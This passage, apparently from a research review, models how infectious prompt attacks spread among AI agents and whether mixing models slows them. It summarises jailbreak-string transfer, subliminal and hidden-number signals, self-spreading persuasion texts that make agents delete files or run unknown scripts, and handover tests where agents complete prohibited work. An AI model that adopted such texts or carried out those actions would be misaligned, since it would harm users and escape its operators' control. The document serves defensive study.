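Garcia and colleagues describe weaknesses in the data. The counts overstate the danger if a listed flaw cannot be exploited, or if a flaw shared by two systems needs a separate exploit for each. They understate it if a flaw also exists in a less popular system that nobody checked. Another study that Garcia and colleagues cite found that 21% of 2,356 security notices affected more than one vendor, though it covered many kinds of software besides operating systems. Separate origins do not guarantee separate failures either, since programs that different teams wrote independently have shown correlated failures.

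### Making copies of one product differ

Artificial diversity is meant to provide the benefits of a mixture without running several products. Its most common form randomises where a program's parts sit in the computer's memory. Many attacks send a program more data than it has room for, so that the excess overwrites a nearby memory address that tells the program what to run next. The attacker has to replace it with the address of something useful, which is the same on every machine running an identical copy. If the operating system places the parts at random each time the program starts, the attacker's address is probably wrong and the program crashes. Users notice no difference, because the program works the same wherever its parts are.

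The idea came partly from biology. In the 1990s, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues argued that computers needed the kind of diversity that protects living populations, and built a tool that varied the layout of part of a program's memory. By the time of the Air Force workshop, Microsoft had built memory randomisation into Windows Vista. Schneider therefore recommended moving quickly from Windows XP to Vista, although Vista randomised the operating system but not yet the applications running on it.

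Attackers found several ways around layout randomization, including repeated guessing. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server on a 32-bit Linux machine, where the code they needed had only about 65,000 possible positions. The server restarted with the same layout after each crash, so they could keep guessing, and they broke in after an average of 216 seconds. Newer 64-bit machines have far more possible positions, but an attacker can also use a second flaw to make the program reveal where its parts are. The workshop's participants worried that even the memory record a computer saves after a failed attack might reveal the layout.

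Even when randomisation stops an attacker from taking over a program, the program may crash, and a military commander may need it to keep running. Randomisation also gives no protection when an attacker abuses something the software is designed to do, such as running code from a web page, because every copy does that in the same way wherever its parts are in memory. This limit is important for language models because an infectious message written in ordinary language works by being read and followed, so shuffling the memory of the machine that runs the model would not stop it.

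### A monoculture failure without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. The update was one of the small files that CrowdStrike regularly sends out to tell Falcon what to look for. According to the company's analysis, it contained a rule that needed 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

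Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost systems they relied on. Macs and Linux machines that ran Falcon kept working.

The 8.5 million affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. By market share this was hardly a monoculture, but CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that others depend on. CrowdStrike sent every machine the same file within about an hour. The fault did not spread from one computer to another, so methods of slowing worms would not have helped. A firm could have limited the damage by running a different security program on some of its computers, and CrowdStrike could have limited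 it by sending the file to a few customers first.

The critics valued uniformity because it lets one competent team repair every machine at once, but the failure shows that it also lets one mistake by that team break them all. A provider that changes a model used by thousands of agents can likewise repair or break all of them at once.

### Which claims held up

Geer and colleagues were right that computers with the same flaws can fail together, and the flaws shared by successive versions of Windows show how long such flaws can last. Their estimate that Windows would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its rivals looks badly wrong. Garcia and colleagues counted fewer than four times as many reported flaws in Windows 2003 as in OpenBSD or NetBSD, and about 1.3 times as many as in Red Hat. Researchers look harder for flaws in popular products, so if these ratios are off, they are probably too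 high.

Their claim that the danger could not be reduced without ending the monoculture was also too strong. Memory randomisation made copies of Windows harder to attack all at once, and Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) noted how much Microsoft's attention to security had changed since the original debate. Geer claimed "total vindication" in 2006, but he was less certain a year later, when he wrote in ACM Queue that whether identical computers help or harm security was the most puzzling question in the subject.

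The proposed cap of 50% would have been crude. It would have left up to half of an industry open to a single attack, and it would have counted products when the evidence suggests counting shared code. A government that ran half its servers on Windows 2003 and half on Windows 2008 could claim to have two systems, but most of the newer one's flaws would also be in the older one. An operator who runs a population of agents on two models from the same family may be making a similar mistake.

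The critics were right about cost and configuration, and right that some uniformity is unavoidable. Computers have to share protocols to communicate, and the flaws that affected the most operating systems were in those protocols. But the critics were wrong to suggest that a second system adds little except work, at least when the two systems have separate origins and do not trust each other.

Neither side compared the rate and size of break-ins at organisations with mixed systems and at similar organisations with uniform ones, a comparison that would have settled the debate. The Air Force workshop found no principled way even to measure how diverse a set of computers is. Garcia and colleagues had to work from lists of flaws because detailed records of intrusions were not widely available.

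## How much does mixing models slow an outbreak?

Epidemiologists can estimate how far an outbreak will spread through a population with different kinds of host, and Wu and colleagues apply the same method to AI agents in a paper from Tencent. The benefit of mixing models depends mostly on how easily an attack crosses from one model to another. Suppose one infected agent would infect three others if every agent ran the same model. Splitting the population evenly among three models cuts that number to 1.2 if attacks spread between models at a tenth of the rate they spread within one, but only to 2 if they spread between models at half that rate.

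### The reproduction number of a uniform population

The reproduction number, R, describes the start of an outbreak, while nearly all the agents are healthy. For a uniform population, Wu and colleagues write it as

R = d · q.

Here q is the agents' susceptibility, and d = λ/γ is the average number of agents that an infected agent exposes before it recovers. The rate at which an infected agent hands material to others is λ, and the rate at which infected agents recover or operators reset them is γ. An agent that hands on material twice an hour and stays infected for three hours has a d of 6. If half of the agents it exposes adopt the attack, q is 0.5 and R is 3, so one infected agent infects three others, which infect nine, which infect 27.

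Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ran a small experiment that fits this formula. They connected six copies of the language model grok-4.3 and started a false claim at one of them. On average, 0.667 neighbours adopted the claim when that agent had two, 1.333 when it had four, and 1.667 when it had five. That is a third of the neighbours each time, so R rose in proportion to d.

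Adding links does not always raise d, though. Niu and colleagues prove that if each agent divides a fixed message budget among its neighbours, R does not depend on how many neighbours it has. To find d, an operator therefore has to count the messages agents read as well as the connections between them.

An R of 3 is a severe case. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R values from 1.3 to 2.1 early in the outbreak in simulated populations of agents, depending on the model. At those values, mixing models doesn't have to reduce the spread as much to stop an outbreak.

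R also does not affect how often outbreaks begin. If each of M decisions has a small, independent probability p of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With 10,000 decisions and a p of one in 10,000, that chance is 63%. A large population will probably produce a first infection sooner or later even without an attacker, and R determines how it spreads from there.

### The infection matrix

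One value of q is not enough for a mixed population, because the chance of infection may depend on both the sender's model and the recipient's. Epidemiologists deal with this by counting the infections that each group causes in each other group. They arrange the counts in a table called the next-generation matrix. Wu and colleagues call theirs K, and its entry for infections that pass from model a to model b is

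K(b,a) = (λ(a→b) / γ(a)) · q(a→b).

Here λ(a→b) is the rate at which an infected agent on model a passes material to agents on model b, and γ(a) is the rate at which agents on model a recover. The last factor, q(a→b), is the probability that an agent on model b adopts the material it receives, averaged over the forms the material might take. The form can matter a lot. In the Tencent tests, one model did no harm when it received three quarters of a harmful record but did harm in 85% of cases when it received the whole record.

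R is the largest eigenvalue of K. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix multiplies some particular mixture without changing its proportions. Whichever model the first infected agent runs on, the proportions of the models among newly infected agents soon settle. After that, each generation of infections is R times the size of the last.

The table shows K for three equally common models when d is 6, q is 0.5 and an attack crosses between models at a tenth of its usual rate. Each column gives the average number of agents that one infected agent infects.

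| Recipient's model | Infected agent on A | Infected agent on B | Infected agent on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

One infected agent on model A infects an average of one more agent on A and 0.1 on each of B and C, or 1.2 in all. Those agents infect an average of 1.02 agents on A and 0.21 on each of the others, or 1.44 in all. That is 1.2 times as many, so R is 1.2.

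R was easy to find here because the columns have equal totals. R always lies between the smallest and largest column totals (Bizzotto, Ball and Britton, 2026, *Bounds on $R_0$ and final epidemic size*).

The off-diagonal entries, which measure infection between classes of agent, can sustain an outbreak that would die out in either class alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with two classes and invented numbers. In the first class, an infected agent infects an average of 0.75 others of its own class, and in the second, 0.45, but infections between the classes raise R to 1.09. When both within-class entries are below 1, R exceeds 1 if the product of the two cross-class entries is greater than the product of the within-class entries' shortfalls from 1. In the example, the cross-class product is 0.22, and the shortfalls, 0.25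 and 0.55, multiply to about 0.14.

*Contagion Networks* (2026) measured a matrix of this kind for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. It tracked the spread of preferences about how to judge answers, not the spread of attacks. The largest eigenvalue was 1.296, only 7% below the 1.391 for fully connected agents that all ran on DeepSeek. The strongest link between two different models was 0.163, so by Bizzotto and colleagues' rule, at least one model's entry for itself must have been about 0.97, or three quarters of the 1.296. Every entry was below 1, so no model could have sustained the spread alone, and the links between models must have raised the eigenvalue enough for the three together to sustain it.

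### An even mixture with random contact

R has a simple formula if n models are equally common, agents meet at random, and each model is equally susceptible to an attack from an agent on the same model. Let c be the transfer ratio, the chance that an attack passes between agents on different models divided by the chance that it passes between agents on the same model.

An infected agent exposes d others, and d/n of them run on each model. Those on its own model adopt the attack with probability q, which makes d·q/n infections. Those on each of the other n − 1 models adopt it with probability c·q, which makes c·d·q/n infections per model. Adding these up gives the same total whatever the infected agent's model, so that total is R:

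R = d · q · (1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

The table gives R when d is 6 and q is 0.5.

| Number of models | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 1/3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 1.65 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The bottom row comes from rewriting the formula as R = d·q·(c + (1 − c)/n). Adding models shrinks only the (1 − c)/n term, so R never falls below c·d·q. If d·q is 3 and c is at least one third, that floor is at least 1, so no number of models can bring R below 1.

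Each added model also helps less than the one before. Going from one model to two gives half of the maximum reduction possible from mixing, and a third model gives another sixth. With d·q at 3, getting R below 1 takes four models if c is 0.1, seven if it is 0.2 and 22 if it is 0.3. Nobody is likely to run 22 models, so in practice c has to be well under a third for mixing to get R below 1.

Mixing models works better at the values that *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured. At 2.1, three models are enough if c is 0.1, and four are enough if it is 0.3. At 1.3, two models are enough if c is below about 0.54.

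Unequal shares weaken the protection. If attacks never cross between models, R is d·q times the share of the most common model. The 50% cap that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems would leave R at 1.5 in the example. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 95% of the agents ran on one model and 5% on another. Those shares would lower R only from 3 to 2.85.

A mixture that leaves R above 1 still slows an outbreak. With an R of 3, the number of new infections first passes a thousand in the seventh generation. It takes ten generations with an R of 2, and 38 with an R of 1.2. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found a median of ten time steps between an agent's infection and the infections it caused. At that pace, an operator would have over 300 more steps to notice the outbreak with an R of 1.2 than with an R of 3.

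Mixing also reduces the final size of the outbreak. In Ma and colleagues' equation for agents that recover without becoming immune, R is α/2γ and the infected share levels off at 1 − 1/R. That is 67% when R is 3, 50% when it is 2 and 17% when it is 1.2. If recovered agents cannot catch the attack again, perhaps because their operator has blocked it, the share that ever catches it, τ, solves 1 − τ = e^(−Rτ), an equation that Bizzotto and colleagues also use. For the same values of R, τ is 94%, 80% and 31%. With three models, most of the population therefore never catches the attack when c is 0.1, but only about a fifth escapes it when c is 0.5.

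### When only the recipient's model matters

The formula for an even mixture assumes that an attack works best on agents running the same model as its sender. This could happen if infected agents rewrite the message and the new wording works especially well on other copies of the same model. If agents copy a fixed text exactly, its success depends only on the recipient's susceptibility, whichever model sent it.

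In that case an infected agent on any model exposes d others at random. If a share s(b) of the population runs on model b, and that model has susceptibility q(b), the infected agent causes d·s(b)·q(b) infections among agents on b. Every column of K is then the same, so the total of any column is R:

R = d · (average susceptibility).

*Beyond network structure* (2014) reaches a matching result for epidemics on networks. When susceptible individuals don't tend to cluster, the relevant eigenvalue is the average susceptibility.

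A uniform population of the most resistant model does at least as well as any mixture, because an average is never lower than its lowest member. If three models have susceptibilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and d is 6, an even mixture has an R of 3. A population that runs only the most resistant model has an R of 0.6, so the attack dies out.

This advantage lasts until somebody breaks the resistant model. Suppose a new attack succeeds against it 90% of the time, and against the other two 10% of the time. R rises to 5.4 in the uniform population but is 2.2 in the mixture, so the mixture still has an outbreak, though a slower and smaller one.

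An even mixture has the same R whether the text stays fixed or agents rewrite it. If an attacker has tuned a fixed text to one of n models, that model has susceptibility q and the others c·q, so the average is again q·(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. With a fixed text, however, the operator's best response is to move every agent to a model the attacker did not target, which lowers R to c·d·q, or 0.3 in the example when c is 0.1. The seed industry did something similar in 1970 when it gave up Texas corn. An operator can do this only after learning which model the text targets, and an attacker who knows that the whole population has moved can write a new text for the new model.

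Choosing the most resistant model also requires testing. *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studied self-spreading ideas among agents, found that susceptibility depended heavily on the model, but that general capability did not predict resistance well.

Unequal susceptibility also makes an outbreak smaller than R alone would suggest, because the most susceptible agents catch the attack early and those left are harder to infect. In the example with susceptibilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, about 75% of the mixed population would eventually catch the attack if no agent could catch it twice, compared with 94% of a uniform population with a susceptibility of 0.5 and the same R of 3. *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where individuals can catch the infection repeatedly. Outbreaks could start faster in varied populations, but a uniform population ended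 with more of its members infected.

### How large an outbreak gets when R is below 1

An R below 1 means that an outbreak will die out, but it may infect many agents first. One infected agent infects R others on average, they infect R² in total, and so on, so the expected size, counting the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

Wu and colleagues give a general version that uses the whole matrix K. It reduces to this one when every column of K has the same total, as in an even mixture.

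With four models and c at 0.1, R is 0.975 and the expected outbreak is 40 agents. If attacks never crossed between models, R would be 0.75 and the expected outbreak only four agents. If c were 0.11, R would be 0.9975 and the expected outbreak 400 agents. An operator could not measure c precisely enough to tell 0.10 from 0.11, so a design that keeps R only just below 1 is unsafe.

Outbreak sizes also vary widely around the average. Suppose agents pass the attack on independently, so that the number each one infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent events. When R is 0.975, more than half of outbreaks stop at one or two agents, but the standard deviation is about 250. A few very large outbreaks account for most of the average of 40. An operator who has seen only a dozen small incidents could easily conclude that the population is safer than it is.

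Chance also matters when R is above 1. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the probability that such an infection dies out anyway as 1/R^m, where m is the number of initial cases. With an R of 1.2, an infection that starts in a single agent dies out 83% of the time. If an attacker starts by infecting ten agents, it dies out only 16% of the time.

Simulations by Niu and colleagues agree fairly well with the formula. They ran 500 outbreaks of a false claim at each setting in networks of 32 agents, and counted an outbreak as established if at least seven agents spread the claim. This happened in 4.6% of runs when R was 0.64, 19.6% when it was 1.2 and 58.4% when it was 2.4. The formula predicts 17% and 58% for the last two. In a small population, then, the chance of an established outbreak rises gradually as R passes 1.

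Some agents can also infect many more others than the rest do. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes this variation with a dispersion parameter, k. When k is below 1, most infected agents infect few others or none, while a few infect many. If R is 2 and agents pass the attack on independently, the first infected agent infects nobody about 14% of the time. With the same R and a k of 0.5, this rises to 45%. Outbreaks then die out more often, and those that survive probably do so because of a few widely read agents.

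### The chance of losing everything

An operator may care more about how many agents one attack can take over than about how fast it spreads. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking a given model in some period, and breaking a model means losing every agent that runs on it. The table compares a population on one model with a population split evenly among three. The last column assumes a 5% chance that a shared flaw breaks all three models together, with their separate risks lowered so that each model still has a 10% chance of being broken overall.

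| Share of agents lost | One model | Three models that fail independently | Three models with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| One third | 0% | 24.3% | 13.5% |
| Two thirds | 0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| All | 10% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

In every column, the expected loss is 10% of the agents. With three independent models, the chance of losing some agents rises from 10% to 27.1%, because the attacker has three chances to succeed. The chance of losing all of them falls from 10% to 0.1%.

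This is a good trade if losing all the agents at once is much worse than losing a third of them three times. A firm whose remaining agents can cover for the lost ones would probably accept it. If the harm grows with the square of the share lost, using three independent models cuts the expected harm by 60%. A firm protecting a secret that every agent can read should refuse the trade, because one broken model is enough to leak the secret and using three makes a leak 2.7 times as likely.

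The shared flaw removes most of the benefit of mixing models. Each of the three models is as reliable as before, but the chance that all three fail together is 5%, up from 0.1% when their failures were independent. If captured agents can take over the others, as can happen among computers that trust each other, the 27.1% chance that at least one independent model fails becomes the chance of losing everything.

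Biologists have also looked for evidence that diversity replaces rare disasters with frequent small losses. A well-known study of honeybees found that infection varied less between genetically diverse colonies, but Paplauskas notes that the researchers struggled to reproduce this result. The arithmetic for AI models is sound if the failures are independent, but the biological evidence that real populations behave this way is limited.

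### What the calculations assume

The weakest part of the argument is the lack of measurements. Wu and colleagues measured how often an agent did harm after receiving a harmful record, but not contact rates, recovery rates, K or R. They warn that a test with a single handoff can't measure R, which would take experiments on whole clusters of agents with every exchange logged. Their harm rates are also an imperfect stand-in for q, because they leave out agents that pass on a harmful plan without acting on it and count agents that time out as harmless, even though they haven't resisted anything.

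Wu and colleagues list several things that could move the threshold away from 1. Populations are finite, so an outbreak runs out of healthy agents. Rules outside the model may block a harmful action. Agents may also meet the same attack repeatedly, while the formula treats each exposure as a new chance to infect. Niu and colleagues' experiment suggests this last point matters. With every agent connected to every other, R was 1.67, which ought to allow further spread after the first round. Yet in the 12 tasks they followed to the end, only a third of the other agents adopted the claim, the same fraction as on first exposure. Agents that had rejected the claim once apparently kept rejecting it.

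Wu and colleagues also mention that agents can fail because of a shared cause. For example, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have misbehaved without contact with other agents. Counting them all as infections would overestimate K. Mixing models might still help if different models respond differently to the same impossible task, but the formula for R would not show how much.

The formula also assumes that agents contact each other at random. R can be higher than it predicts if agents on the weakest model mostly talk to each other, or if a few agents talk to everyone. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) estimated an R of 1.08 for false claims among six differing agents, and 1.21 when a few of them had most of the connections. These were ordinary errors, not attacks, but they suggest that a mixed population can have an R above 1. A defence that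 checked claims, adjusted how far agents trusted each other and isolated unreliable ones lowered the overall R to 0.81 without changing the models.

In the model, agents also recover at a fixed rate, whoever they talk to. In *Mind Viruses*, when agents started with a warning about self-spreading ideas, the agent under attack often persuaded the infected one to drop the idea. In that case, contact with a resistant agent shortens the infection, so R calculated from one-way spread would be too high.

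*The Failure of R 0* points out that the value of R can depend on which events the modeller counts as new infections and which as continuations of old ones, although this choice doesn't change whether R is above 1. If an agent recovers and then picks up the attack again from its own files, one analyst might count a second infection and another a longer first one. Comparing R between a uniform and a mixed population makes sense only if the same counting rule applies to both.

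All these calculations also hold c fixed, but an attacker can try to raise it by writing one message that works on several models. An operator who relies on a low c is assuming that the attacker hasn't done that yet.

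## Does an attack on one model work on others?

How often an attack transfers from one model to another ranges from almost never to most of the time. Attacks that depend on one model's particular weights tend to fail on models with a separate origin. Attacks in ordinary language often work on several models, although a few models resist them almost completely. This matters because mixing models can stop a severe outbreak only if the transfer ratio, c, is well below a third.

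To measure c directly, researchers would have to infect an agent on one model, let it write to an agent on another, and record how often the recipient adopts the attack. They would then repeat this with both agents on the same model and divide the first rate by the second. Most studies instead prepare a text or picture using one model and show it to others. This measures how susceptible each recipient is to a fixed attack, but not whether an infected agent would pass the attack on in a form that still works.

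### Optimised strings and images

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used a computer search to find strings of words and symbols, mostly gibberish to a human reader, that made open models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The search needed a model's weights to calculate how each small change to a string would alter the answer. The team searched on open models descended from Meta's LLaMA, then tried the strings on commercial models whose weights they could not see. They tried several strings on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. By that measure, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of requests to GPT-3.5 and about 2% of requests to Claude 2.

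One of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this could explain why the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models. If so, Vicuna inherited the weakness from ChatGPT, much as Windows 2008 inherited flaws from Windows 2003. An operator who counted companies to judge diversity would have missed this connection, because the models came from different companies.

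Strings like these make poor infectious attacks, though. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thought Virus* that an agent rarely repeats such a string word for word when it writes to the next agent, and a paraphrase usually destroys the effect. Other researchers have found strings that make a model repeat them, but according to *Mind Viruses*, these leave the agent unable to do any other work, which an operator would probably notice.

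Attacks that use altered images seem to transfer between models even less. In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tuned images to break the safeguards of models that read both images and text, and tested more than 40 such models. The images worked on the models they were tuned against but had little or no effect on the rest, even when the models shared an image encoder or a language model. The team saw partial transfer only between near-copies, such as two models that started from the same weights and trained on slightly different data.

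This result weakens the worry that a shared image encoder would let a picture like the one in *Agent Smith* infect agents running on different models. In that simulation, the agents' image search had to select the picture, and the picture had to make the model misbehave. If every agent used the same search tool, the picture could still reach all of them, but Schaeffer's results suggest that it would not affect most models unless they were closely related to the one the attacker had used.

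Attacks that people wrote by hand transferred between models in two competitions. In 2025 Andy Zou, Maxwell Lin and colleagues reported on a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their operators' rules. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Attacks often transferred between models and between tasks, and larger or more capable models were not much safer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a later competition that tested 13 models on instructions hidden in material that an agent reads while it works. Contestants broke every model, but their success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of their strategies worked across several model families.

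Neither competition gives a value for c, because contestants could adapt their attacks to each model. But attacks succeeded seventeen times as often on the worst model as on the best, so the choice of model can matter more than the number of models.

### Hidden statistical signals

Some influences pass between models through text that looks meaningless. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists became fonder of owls too, although the lists never mentioned animals.

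Cloud and colleagues tested whether subliminal learning passes traits between different models. It generally did so only when the two models shared a base model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, since each picked up traits when trained on numbers the other had generated, but OpenAI had apparently started both from the same initial weights. The exception therefore fits the explanation, and it shows that traits can pass between products with different names. In an agent population, subliminal learning would matter mainly if operators trained some agents on the output of others, because it works by changing weights.

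Weckbecker and colleagues looked for a similar effect in ordinary messages, with no training involved. They connected six agents in a line and told the first one, in its system prompt, to love a three-digit number. They had tried every number from 000 to 999 and chosen from those that most increased the model's tendency to name a particular animal. The first agent talked to the second about the number, the second talked to the third, and so on. The researchers then asked each agent for its favourite animal, and discarded the conversations (under 1%) in which any agent had mentioned the animal by name.

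With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and lions as the target, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as before any conversation, averaged over ten chosen numbers. The last agent in the line named it 3.1 times as often. With the most effective number, the figures were about 1,386 times and 9.4 times. The multiples can be this large because the model almost never named lions to begin with. Conversations about random numbers also raised the rate, so part of the effect comes from any odd conversation, but the chosen numbers raised it significantly more. Weckbecker and colleagues also found that the method may make agents further down the line less truthful on a test of common misconceptions.

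The effect shrank at each step in the chain, so it would probably disappear in a long chain even if every agent ran the same model. But it is hard to detect, because no message contains anything a filter would recognise as harmful.

Weckbecker and colleagues ran their networks on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately, so they did not test transfer between the two. They predict that in a mixed system, agents on several models might come to like the number, but only those on the model the attacker studied would come to like the animal, because the link between number and animal is specific to each model. If they are right, c for the harmful behaviour is close to zero. An agent on another model could still talk fondly about the number and pass it to an agent on the original model, without showing the bias itself. Mixing models would then reduce misbehaviour more than it reduced the spread of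 the message.

In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) give a reason to doubt that hidden signals always stay within one model. They varied irrelevant details in a prompt, such as which animals appeared in a list, how a dull story was phrased, and where its typos fell, and measured how each choice shifted the model's answer to an unrelated question. The effects were tiny but roughly additive. By choosing a paraphrase for every sentence of one story, they moved Qwen3-8B's answer to a moral question from "no" with 94% probability to "yes" with more than 99.9% probability.

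Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that prompts they built using one model tended to push other models in the same direction. They tested 16 open models from several companies that answer without reasoning first, as well as reasoning models. They suggest that the models share response biases, which is plausible because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Any model trained on enough English may slightly associate wasps with harshness, whereas an association between a number and an animal in one model is an accident of its training.

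Their experiments test single answers to two-option questions, and the prompts do not spread themselves. If the cue depends on exact wording, an agent that paraphrases the message would lose it. A cue hidden in a file that agents copy unchanged might survive. So hidden signals may have a c well above zero when they rely on common associations, but there is less reason to expect them to start an outbreak.

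### Persuasion in plain text

An attacker can also persuade agents. *Mind Viruses* studied this in two settings, using texts that get an agent to adopt an idea or carry out an action and then recommend it to other agents. In an automated search, a language model rewrote candidate texts over several rounds, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

In the coding setting, six agents shared a workspace and took programming tasks from a queue. One of them started with a self-spreading idea in its system prompt and could only send messages to the others. The ideas included a love of whales, advocacy for AI welfare, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over people. After 30 turns, another model read each agent's private notes and counted the agent as infected only if the notes clearly promoted the idea.

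The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune to it. The idea of AI welfare, which the researchers treated as harmless, spread on all of these models except DeepSeek V3.2. That model did not write the idea down, apparently because it was bad at using its notes. The ideas spread much less when the infected agent could reach only one colleague, because that colleague usually failed to pass them on.

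The other setting, called the virus chain, imitated a large network in which agents meet briefly. Two agents had ten turns each to talk, then lost their context and kept only their files. One of each agent's files held its personality and goals, and the harness copied this file into the system prompt whenever the agent restarted. The infected agent then met a new partner, and so on down the chain.

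Some texts in the chain included an instruction to leave an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly change how the agent labelled its code, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. The search found texts that spread each of these four instructions on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Infection rates stayed roughly level from one agent to the next because the texts included instructions to copy them exactly. An agent with the text in its personality file infected its next partner 55% of the time, compared with 17% for an agent that had stored the text in another file. At 55%, an outbreak would grow if each infected agent met two others.

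#### How far models differed

None of the action texts worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers put one in the first agent's personality file, the agent deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less when its personality file was almost empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Even when the researchers ran their search directly against Sonnet 4.6, they could hardly persuade the first agent, let alone start a chain.

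These results make it hard to choose a mixture of models by provider. Sonnet and Haiku come from the same company, but one was immune to texts that spread easily on the other. GPT-5.4 was immune to AI supremacy in the coding team but susceptible to the action texts in the chain, so resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to resistance to another. Agents were also easier to infect when they had no task, and more suspicious when they thought they were on social media. An operator would need to test each model in the harness it will use.

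Staff and fellows at Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran this study, so the finding that a Claude model was the most resistant deserves an outside check. The search also tuned its texts to Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which could exaggerate how susceptible those two are compared with the other models.

#### Whether the texts crossed between models

The researchers developed the action texts on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it was harder to infect, and the texts usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash as well. They developed the harmful ideology texts on Gemini 3 Flash because the search always failed on Haiku, and those texts did not spread on Haiku afterwards. Texts that work on a resistant model tend to work on a weaker one, but transfer in the other direction often fails. For a pair such as Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, c from the more resistant model to the weaker one could exceed 1, because the weaker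 model may adopt the text more readily than the model that sent it.

These comparisons seem to have changed the model for a whole chain or team at a time, so they measure how well a text suits each model, not what happens when an agent on one model rewrites the text for an agent on another. In one chain, rewriting turned a message about the dominance of the American technology industry into one about the importance of the computer's operating system after several meetings, and the message kept spreading about as well as before. *Mind Viruses* predicts that an ideology would be harder to keep intact in a more varied pool of agents, which is reasonable. But the chain results suggest that a garbled idea can still spread, and exact copying avoids the garbling.

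#### The effect of a warning

A short warning did more to stop the action texts than any change of model except the switch to Sonnet 4.6. The researchers added a paragraph to the agents' personality file saying that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that an agent should refuse any request that asked it both to do something and to pass the request on. The action texts then stopped spreading. The researchers restarted their search for texts that spread, this time against warned agents on Haiku 4.5. After 15 rounds and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond one agent.

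The warning works because a successful text has to contain a fairly open request to be passed on. It would probably do little against Weckbecker and colleagues' hidden numbers, where no message contains a suspicious request. The search was also fairly basic, and *Mind Viruses* notes that a text that first persuades the model to ignore its system prompt might get past the warning.

#### Moltbook

To see whether such texts spread outside the laboratory, the researchers examined 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They excluded about half as spam for a single token, then used a keyword search and a language model to narrow the rest to about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that seemed to be attempts to start something self-spreading.

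None of these attempts had clearly spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted at regular intervals produced most of the traffic, and other agents stopped soon after they did. A mock religion that also became popular with people on the wider internet lasted a little longer, but human owners may have caused some of its spread. The team also tried to spread its own texts through a copy of Moltbook. These attempts failed too, except for a moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash with a text that got the agent to run a script that rewrote its personality file.

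Nobody controlled which models the Moltbook agents used, so the result is not evidence that model diversity protects agents. The attack's failures in the team's copy of Moltbook had other causes. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the attack text.

### Handing unsafe work to another model

The Tencent handover test comes closest to measuring c. In it, Wu and colleagues told agents to continue the record of a predecessor that was about to do something prohibited. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with weakened refusals wrote all of the records, and four models, including that same version, received them in their original form. The table shows how often each model did harm across the 20 scenarios, each run once. Its last column divides each model's rate by Qwen's, which gives a rough c if doing harm counts as adopting the attack.

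| Recipient | Ordinary task | Direct malicious request | Unsafe record | Rate relative to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 0.89 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 0.58 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 0.42 |

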